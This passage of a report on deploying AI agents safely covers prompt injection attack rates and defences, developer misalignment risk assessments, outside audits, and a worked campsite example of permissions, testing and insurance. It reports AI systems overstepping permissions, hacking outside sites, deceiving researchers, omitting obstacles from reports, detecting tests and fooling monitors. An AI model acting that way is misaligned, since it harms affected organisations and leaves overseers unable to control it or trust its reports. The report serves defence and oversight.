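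Segal also called the theft the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. It is the largest, but hackers had used victims' AI tools before. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, that prompted AI coding agents already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

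Segal's advice is mostly about the human part of the attack. He recommends that programmers run a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine, which would have kept the coding assignment off Engineer B's work computer. Segal also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while job hunting, because such an employee has a strong reason to keep quiet. There is no evidence that anyone at Binance did so.

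### How often attacks still fool the models

Developers defend agents against prompt injection by training the model to ignore it, running classifiers over the text the agent reads, and asking the user to confirm risky actions. Training and classifiers have improved a good deal, but neither is reliable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

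An attacker can usually try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt is less reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 4.6 against an attacker that kept adjusting its approach. No attack worked when the model was writing code. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

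If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in practically every case long before the 200th attempt. In about a fifth of cases all 200 attempts failed, so the model must have been much more robust in some situations than in others. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular job, though the variation is some help to a company choosing what to use an agent for.

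Defences also tend to be weaker than their inventors' tests suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had very low attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The models in all these measurements are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but an attacker who can study a defence will still have the advantage of tailoring attacks to it.

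### Permissions that hold when the model is fooled

A limit enforced outside the model could have stopped EchoLeak. If Copilot's answers had been unable to load images from outside addresses, the last step of the attack would have failed, even if the model had followed every instruction in the email. Similarly, a malicious skill can do much less harm to an OpenClaw user who runs the agent on a separate machine with no passwords or wallets on it.

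At Binance, the obvious limit would have been to let the AI tool act only with the permissions of whoever was using it. An intruder at Engineer B's computer could then have done only what Engineer B could do. We don't know whether the tool already worked this way. If it did, Engineer B had permission to reach colleagues' computers, and that permission was the problem. A deployment token with narrower permissions might also have stopped the theft at the last step, even though the hackers controlled all three computers.

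*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, an agent design that limits what injected instructions can do. It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. Because the planning model never reads the untrusted text, an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks private data from being sent to anyone the rules don't allow.

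An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The loss is fairly small, but somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for approval too often will start to click "yes" without reading.

Even with good limits, an outsider can still misuse whatever the agent needs to do its job. CaMeL can't stop a malicious email from making the agent's summary of that email misleading, and a clever complaint may get a customer service agent to send a refund that nobody is owed. The company can limit each loss by requiring a person to approve refunds above a set amount.

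## How AI developers judge the risk that remains

Controls can fail unnoticed, so a developer has to judge how much risk remains with its controls in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment as "low" as of 15 July. Roughly, Anthropic counts a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

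That rating had risen gradually during the year. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

The rating covers only catastrophes. Anthropic considered how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make severe harm more likely later. It listed eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code for future models to use, and copying itself to outside computers.

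A break-in at a stranger's website is harmful, but it isn't a catastrophe in this sense. So Anthropic could know about the break-ins during Irregular's tests and still rate the risk low. The rating therefore helps little in predicting the next intrusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic had left cyber risks out of its main categories.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

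Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product of three factors:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

It then adds up the results for three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has seen it, but expects little catastrophic harm from it | Likely |
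| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

The argument depends most on Anthropic's view that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs. In its tests, the models were poor at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing out their steps.

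Anthropic often argues that it would have seen signs of a serious fault if one existed. That reasoning fails if the model can hide the signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if it were wrong about the model's covert capabilities.

Anthropic's second kind of evidence comes from alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave. Anthropic had deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to spot. It became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face intrusion. Another weakness is that a developer knows what its tests measure and may end up training models to pass them. According to thezvi, Claude raised this concern in a review of the assessment that Anthropic included in the report.

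Anthropic's case for monitoring is that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and staff need to catch only one. A monitor that caught 10 percent of attempts would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30, if each attempt were independent. But attempts aren't independent if the monitor has a blind spot, because it could miss all 30 for the same reason, much as Anthropic's offline monitor repeatedly accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

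thezvi also doubted that Anthropic would notice in time. It had found its own models' break-ins only after the news from OpenAI prompted it to look.

The last kind of evidence is security measures. Anthropic restricts access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), runs training and tests in sandboxes, and reviews changes to its code. These measures matter most for irreversible harm. For example, if a model copied itself to outside computers, detecting it afterwards might be too late.

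Anthropic's claims together implied a "very low" risk from the pathways it had analysed, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. It had good reason for doubt. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the case for it

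On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Reviewers who read the internal version of Anthropic's report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

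A reader can accept the conclusion and still reject the argument for it. An engineer, for example, might expect an old bridge to hold because only bicycles cross it, even without evidence that the steel is sound.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" review only on Anthropic's report. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check the facts against its logs.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

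METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do the work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

### Why the estimate weakens as models improve

Developers can reasonably judge a risk to be low when a model's capability is limited, because it is easier to test whether a model can do something than whether it would. But evidence of limited capability goes out of date.

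Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting catastrophic sabotage, and an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000. If the next model is just as likely to try but would succeed 1 time in 10, the risk rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000, even though the model is no worse aligned.

Greater capability also weakens the other evidence. If a model is better at hiding its intentions, passing an alignment test or triggering no monitoring alerts is less reassuring, so several parts of the estimate can get worse at once. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

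Developers can rerun their tests on each new model, but the tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score near the top. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it.

The estimates may also be going out of date faster. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a yearly assessment would be of little use. Anthropic's "low" rating was a month old when the company published it and three months old when METR's review came out.

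Limited capability also makes some risks seem small enough to leave out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how one agent could pass an ambitious, harmful goal to others through text they share. The post calls this quite unlikely for now because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. OpenAI's agents have already adopted one another's goals through a message board, though those goals were about passing a test.

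### Assessing a whole company

Developers often assess a model just before releasing it, but a model can do harm before then. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased research model. How much harm an unreleased model can do depends partly on what access the company gives its agents and whether anyone responds to alerts.

METR tried a broader approach in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be published, and then wrote one report about all four.

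METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

Means and opportunity largely correspond to capability, access and weak controls in the four-step argument. The four steps don't include motive, although it helps explain why models in the same test set-up behaved so differently.

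METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The July intrusion roughly fits that judgement, because OpenAI's agents organised an unauthorised attack but still depended on OpenAI's test to keep running.

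Assessing a whole company gives less precise results. METR's conclusion covers the four companies' agents in general, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which company had the weakest controls.

### How OpenAI's judgement stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on what went wrong. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

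On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest AI model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

The model's main selling point was that it could work unsupervised for longer, which made these faults more serious because it had more time to exceed its permissions before anyone noticed. The same rate of misbehaviour might have been tolerable in a model that asked for approval every few minutes.

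OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, it failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

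So OpenAI accepted a known fault that it could partly control, rather than requiring the new model to be better in every respect. The model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good scores somewhat less reassuring.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a launch, even at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that the standard for passing them is right, since OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it.

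Cancelling a model's release also does not reduce the risk from using it inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use as well as release. It applied a similar test to training. The large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had held back after the Hugging Face intrusion restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

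### What outside assessors can see and publish

An outside assessor can check a developer's judgement only as far as the developer's terms allow. Those terms changed considerably during 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March | Top internal models and private information | Companies could remove or anonymise their private information | No company could block the report, but any could withdraw silently |
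| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could remove anything, but removed nothing | Anthropic could veto it |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Only narrow categories set in advance | Anthropic has no veto |
| Four groups working with OpenAI, announced in November | Within a scope agreed with each group | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Groups publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

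Because companies could withdraw from the pilot silently, one that disliked METR's findings could have left before approving the use of its private information, keeping bad news from the public. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It needs good relations with the companies to do its work and says this affected its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

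The October arrangement gives METR more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and it encourages its employees to share information with them.

Anthropic can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

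Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The team has similar access, but it can only publish what it finds, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. With several groups, the public depends less on any one group's judgement or relationship with OpenAI. But "confidential information" could cover far more than Anthropic's fixed categories. Delays also matter, because a finding about one model is less useful once its successor is out.

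Even an assessor with very good access may have to leave out its best evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

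In the related assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

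Anthropic's reason for the redaction is understandable, but the redaction means that other researchers, and customers deciding whether to deploy a model, have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it themselves.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

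Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it, but developers seldom make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself, because researchers can't develop common standards from judgements they can't examine.

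## How an organisation decides whether an agent is safe enough to deploy

Developers' risk reports deal mainly with catastrophes. A company that wants to connect an agent to its customer records has the narrower task of working out the worst the agent could do there and whether the company could recover. Governments published advice on this in 2026.

### The joint government guidance

The fullest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies sort the risks into five categories.

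| Category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then approves payments with the agent's permissions |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A customer support agent checks its permissions only once, and an attacker exploits the outdated approval |
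| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one caused it |

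One incident can fall into several categories. The PocketOS deletion involved an overly broad token (privilege), an interface with no delay (design) and a bad guess by the agent (behaviour). An organisation can use the categories as a checklist, but not to measure how large each risk is.

The agencies recommend classifying each action an agent might take by its impact, its likelihood and whether anyone could reverse it. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

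Their central advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An organisation should start with a clearly defined task, then give the agent more access and independence in steps as the evidence improves. If something goes wrong, it should take away some of that independence. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice on 24 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

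The agencies don't define "low-risk". An agent's access is a better guide to its risk than the description of its task, which can be misleading. The agent in the PocketOS incident had a harmless-sounding task, roughly to fix a small fault in a test system.

An agent's record in the early steps also says little about how it will behave with more access. Sorting 50,000 emails correctly is almost no evidence of how an agent would behave with a payment system, so each increase in access is partly a new experiment. Increasing access in steps is still sensible because the first mistakes are likely to do little damage.

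The UK's National Cyber Security Centre emphasised people more in its own summary, which New Business republished. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Those people also need the authority and the incentive to step in. Naming them is not enough, since OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue in June.

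### What boards have to decide

Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which in a company is ultimately a matter for the board. On 5 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published guidance with questions for boards to ask management:

- What assumptions lie behind the current risk assessments, and could advanced AI invalidate them?
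- Could small weaknesses in the company's systems and suppliers combine into a serious incident?
- If attacks took hours instead of days, could the company still detect them and respond?
- Could it keep its most important services running after losing a critical system?

Most of this guidance is about attackers who use AI. It covers the company's own agents mainly in a line recommending that staff and services, "including AI agents", have the minimum access their duties require. Boards can find more in the institute's guide to AI governance. *Governing AI in the agentic era* (Shaw, 2026) says the guide's second edition reflects the move from chatbots to agents.

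The questions about attackers are still useful for judging an agent. A company that can detect damage within minutes and restore its data the same day is better protected whether the damage comes from a criminal or from its own software.

Australia's financial regulators met more than 380 organisations in June and July, and on 27 August published a joint statement of what they expect, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. One regulator expects boards to know enough about AI to oversee its use.

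A board's answer is most useful when staff can check a plan against it. An engineer can use "We can't lose more than an hour of bookings" to decide whether to connect the agent, but "We have a low appetite for AI risk" is too vague for that.

### An invented example

Suppose a company takes bookings for several hundred campsites. Customers report about 10,000 faulty bookings a month, with wrong dates or duplicate entries, and the company wants a coding agent to fix them. In each run, the agent reads one complaint, finds the fault, writes a short script and runs it on the live database. An incident is any run in which the agent changes, deletes or discloses data it should have left alone.

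| | First proposal | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The programmers' own account, which can read, change or delete anything | Can read and change only the booking in the complaint; can't delete; the credential expires after the run |
| Worst actions | Deletes every booking and the backups; sends out all customers' details | Corrupts or discloses one booking, unless it gets past the permissions |
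| Controls | A language model checks each script before it runs | The same check, a trial run on a copy of the database, no open internet access, and backups in a separate account |
| Owner | "The engineering team" | The head of bookings, who approves the agent's access and answers for its mistakes; the on-call engineer can stop it |
| Stopping rule | Staff decide at the time | Stop every run if the agent uses a credential nobody gave it, touches another booking or loses its monitor; only the owner can approve a restart |

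Much of the right-hand column follows official advice. Britain's NCSC issued further interim recommendations on 20 August, after several incidents with AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists short-lived credentials, a separate identity for each agent, named responsibility and a way to stop an agent immediately.

The centre also told organisations to include every key and logged-in session an agent can reach when they assess the damage it could do. Under the first proposal, that would include any password the programmers had left in a file.

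The stopping rule lists events that an engineer can recognise without knowing what the agent intended. An agent may have a harmless reason for trying a stranger's password, but the engineer can find that out after stopping it.

### What 1,000 clean trials show

The company tests the agent 1,000 times on a copy of the database, with the other controls switched off, and sees no incident. An agent that causes an incident in 1 out of 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 37 percent chance of passing this test, so the result doesn't mean the rate is zero.

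The company can work out how bad the agent might be by looking for the highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time. If the chance of an incident in each run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is:

(1 − *p*)^1,000

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000, which is the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound.

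At 10,000 runs a month, a rate of 3 in 1,000 means 30 incidents a month. The real figure may be much lower, but this test can't rule out 30. If one incident had occurred in the 1,000 trials, the upper bound would have been about 47 a month.

More trials would lower the bound, but the company would need 30,000 clean trials to bring it down to one incident a month and 360,000 to bring it down to one a year. Testing alone quickly becomes impractical for accidents that are rare but very expensive.

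### Controls that fail together

The company now adds controls that catch bad scripts before they run. The number of incidents that still get through is:

incidents without controls × share the first control misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each control misses 10 percent of bad scripts when tested alone. The result depends heavily on whether they miss the same ones.

| Controls | Incidents a month, starting from 30 |
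|---|---|
| One control | 3 |
| Two controls that fail independently | 0.3 |
| Two controls, where the second misses half of what the first misses | 1.5 |
| Two controls, where the second fails whenever the first does | 3 |

In the last row, the second control adds expense and reassurance but no protection. This can easily happen if both controls are language models that read the agent's own explanation. The reasoning that misled Anthropic's offline monitor might well have misled a second monitor. Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same thing, as when OpenAI gave all its test agents the same Artifactory credentials.

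The campsite company's trial run on a copy of the database is a better check to pair with the language model, because it counts how many bookings change and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. Both checks could still miss the same harmful script, for instance if the copy is out of date.

The six agencies recommend overlapping controls and several independent monitoring systems. They also suggest having a second agent check each new task against the organisation's policy. The second agent will be less independent if both run on the same model.

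A company can test for shared failure by planting bad scripts and recording which control catches each one. The test needs many scripts. If the first control misses 5 out of 50, its measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be above 20 percent. Only those five scripts show how well the second control works when the first has failed, and five is too few for a reliable estimate.

### Why live use may differ from the trials

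These calculations are valid only if the trials resemble real work. The agencies warn that current tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions". They think these weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

One reason is that tests can miss rare situations. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly except when its credential fails, when it looks for another one 20 percent of the time. If credentials fail in 1 of every 200 live runs, 10,000 runs a month will produce 10 incidents. But if the test credentials always work, the agent will pass every trial, and running 100,000 more won't reveal the problem. A good test therefore includes broken credentials, missing files and impossible tasks, since agents in several of the 2026 incidents overstepped after getting stuck.

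Another reason is that strangers write the real complaints, so one could contain a prompt injection, unlike the complaints staff wrote for the test. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it repeatedly, so incidents may arrive in a burst instead of evenly over the month.

The agent may also behave differently in deployment than it did in trials. The agencies note that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them. The vendor may also replace the model behind the agent, in which case the old trials tested a model the company no longer uses.

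Supervised live work avoids some of these problems. In the first month, the agent could write each script and a person could decide whether to run it. If all 10,000 scripts turned out to be safe, the upper bound would fall from 30 incidents a month to 3, and this evidence would come from real complaints.

At two minutes a script, reviewers would spend about 333 hours, roughly two people's full-time work. They would also get bored, and might then approve a bad script and record it as safe. The company could reduce this risk by planting a few bad scripts to check whether reviewers were still paying attention.

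### Why limits on damage matter more than test scores

The calculation so far includes the number of incidents but not the cost of each one. Suppose losing every booking would cost the campsite company $400,000, while fixing one corrupted booking would cost $40.

Under the first proposal, any incident could in principle destroy the whole database. If every incident did, the expected loss would be $120,000 a month, even with two independent controls and 0.3 incidents a month. After the review, the agent can normally damage only one booking at a time, so 30 incidents a month would cost $1,200, even if no monitor caught any of them.

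The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the permissions, because they can fail too. If 1 incident in 1,000 got past them and destroyed the database, that would add $12,000 a month, ten times the cost of all the ordinary mistakes. If separate backups cut the cost of losing the database to $20,000, the added cost would fall to $600 a month.

These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate some of them, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact amounts. A test score predicts how the agent will behave, and the prediction may be wrong for any of the reasons above. A permission limit holds even when the prediction is wrong, unless the agent finds a way past it.

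Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies similarly want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

Being able to reverse an agent's actions doesn't protect personal data. Once an outsider has seen a customer's address, the company can't undo the disclosure the way it could restore a deleted booking. The only dependable limit is to keep the agent from reading more personal data than it needs.

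Test scores help a company choose between models and reject one that is plainly careless, and a lower incident rate spares staff a lot of tedious repair work. But a good score is a poor reason to let an agent do something the company couldn't recover from.

### What organisations do in practice

Most of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell protection for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security standards, published three such surveys in the spring of 2026. Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questions.

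| Sponsor and what it sells | Responses | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity, agent security | 445, September and November 2025 | 53% had agents exceed their permissions; 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year |
| Token Security, agent security | 418, January 2026 | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year; 82% had found agents they didn't know about |
| Aembit, access management | 228, January 2026 | 74% said agents often get more access than they need; 43% used shared service accounts for agents |

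The incident rates are hard to interpret. The rise from 47 to 65 percent within a few months probably reflects differences in the questions and respondents more than a real increase in incidents. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it*, a June 2026 announcement by Economist Enterprise, put the share of organisations that had a disruptive incident at 98 percent. Rubrik, a data security company, supported that research.

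Incident figures depend on what people count as an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says that every incident reported in the Token Security survey had a material effect on the business. Agents presumably make trivial mistakes too, so respondents may have reported only the harmful ones.

Sponsors can also overstate survey results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the chief executive of Zenity, the sponsor, says that scope violations are routine for nine in ten organisations. Only 53 percent of respondents said that their agents had exceeded their permissions. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8 percent who said that their agents never do.

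The answers about working practices are more useful, because sponsors have less to gain from any particular answer. In the Token Security survey, 53 percent of respondents let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, which is close to the official advice. Another 13 percent gave agents full autonomy, so 66 percent let agents do at least some work without approval, similar to the 70 percent that Zorz reported.

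Enforcement looks weaker. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38 percent of respondents required a person's approval, 24 percent required a log entry, and only 11 percent blocked the action automatically. A log entry helps only after the action, which would have been too late at PocketOS.

Many organisations also don't know who owns their agents. In the Zenity survey, only 15 percent said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 31 percent let agents operate under a human user's identity. If one of those agents causes an incident, its actions may be logged under the name of an employee who wasn't involved.

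Some companies therefore probably miss incidents altogether. In *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026), Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, imagines a developer giving a coding agent a long task and walking away, and asks, "would you catch it if it started to hack Hugging Face?" Korman sells security too, but OpenAI was itself slow to recognise its agents, which suggests that many companies would not catch it.

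The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses. It comes from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has less of a commercial interest in the results. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24 percent had security practices to manage its risks, 38 percent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 percent had no plans to.

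Most of these businesses were small, and the question covered any kind of AI, including plain chatbots. The fieldwork ended in December 2025, before the joint guidance came out. Even so, the survey suggests that the careful process in the campsite example is far from normal.

### Who bears the loss

If the campsite agent deletes every booking, the company, the campsites and the campers bear the first losses. Who ends up paying for them depends on contracts, the law and insurance.

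The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thinks that operators seldom recover their losses from the vendor. If he is right, the company would probably have to bear its own losses, though its contract could make its position better or worse. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $30,000, the company would bear at least $370,000 of a $400,000 loss, even if it could prove that a fault in the model caused the loss. The company should therefore read the liability clause before it gives the agent credentials.

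The six agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. Such a policy settles responsibility within the organisation, but it can't take away a customer's right to sue.

The law is less settled when an agent breaks into someone else's systems. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* raised the possibility of criminal liability under computer misuse laws. It also noted that taking live data creates legal risks for both the victim and Anthropic, because British and European data protection rules would typically require someone to notify a regulator. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular would say whether any of the victims were considering legal action.

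Insurance used to cover many AI losses by default because the policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and insurers are now ending it, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" such systems, including those that write code.

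Nobody yet knows how much difference these exclusions will make. Joe Lam, who helped write them, could not say how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. This could matter more to the campsite company than the general liability exclusion, because campsites would probably complain about a faulty service rather than an injury.

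By contrast, Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, reports that leading cyber insurers now add wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. However, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

A more basic difficulty with agents is that insurers usually write cyber policies for incidents involving an intruder. There was no intruder at PocketOS, because the company's own agent used a valid token. Salangsang therefore thinks that the more autonomy a company gives its agents, the less likely its policy is to pay out. The law firm Jones Day (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI system fails.

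Insurers are still working out how their policies should treat AI agents. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were all reviewing their wording in August. One open question is whether an autonomous agent fits the definition of an attacker. The law firm Fenwick warns that because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a company may hold several policies and find that none of them covers the whole loss.

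Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. If one popular model developed a fault, thousands of customers could lose data in the same week. This is another example of shared failure, because all of them depend on the same model vendor. Some insurers exclude such events, Salangsang notes, so a company may have the least cover for an accident it could do nothing to prevent.

Many businesses have little cyber insurance. In the DSIT survey, 47 percent of British businesses had some cover, but only 10 percent had a dedicated policy. Another 22 percent didn't know whether they had any, even though the respondents were the people most responsible for security.

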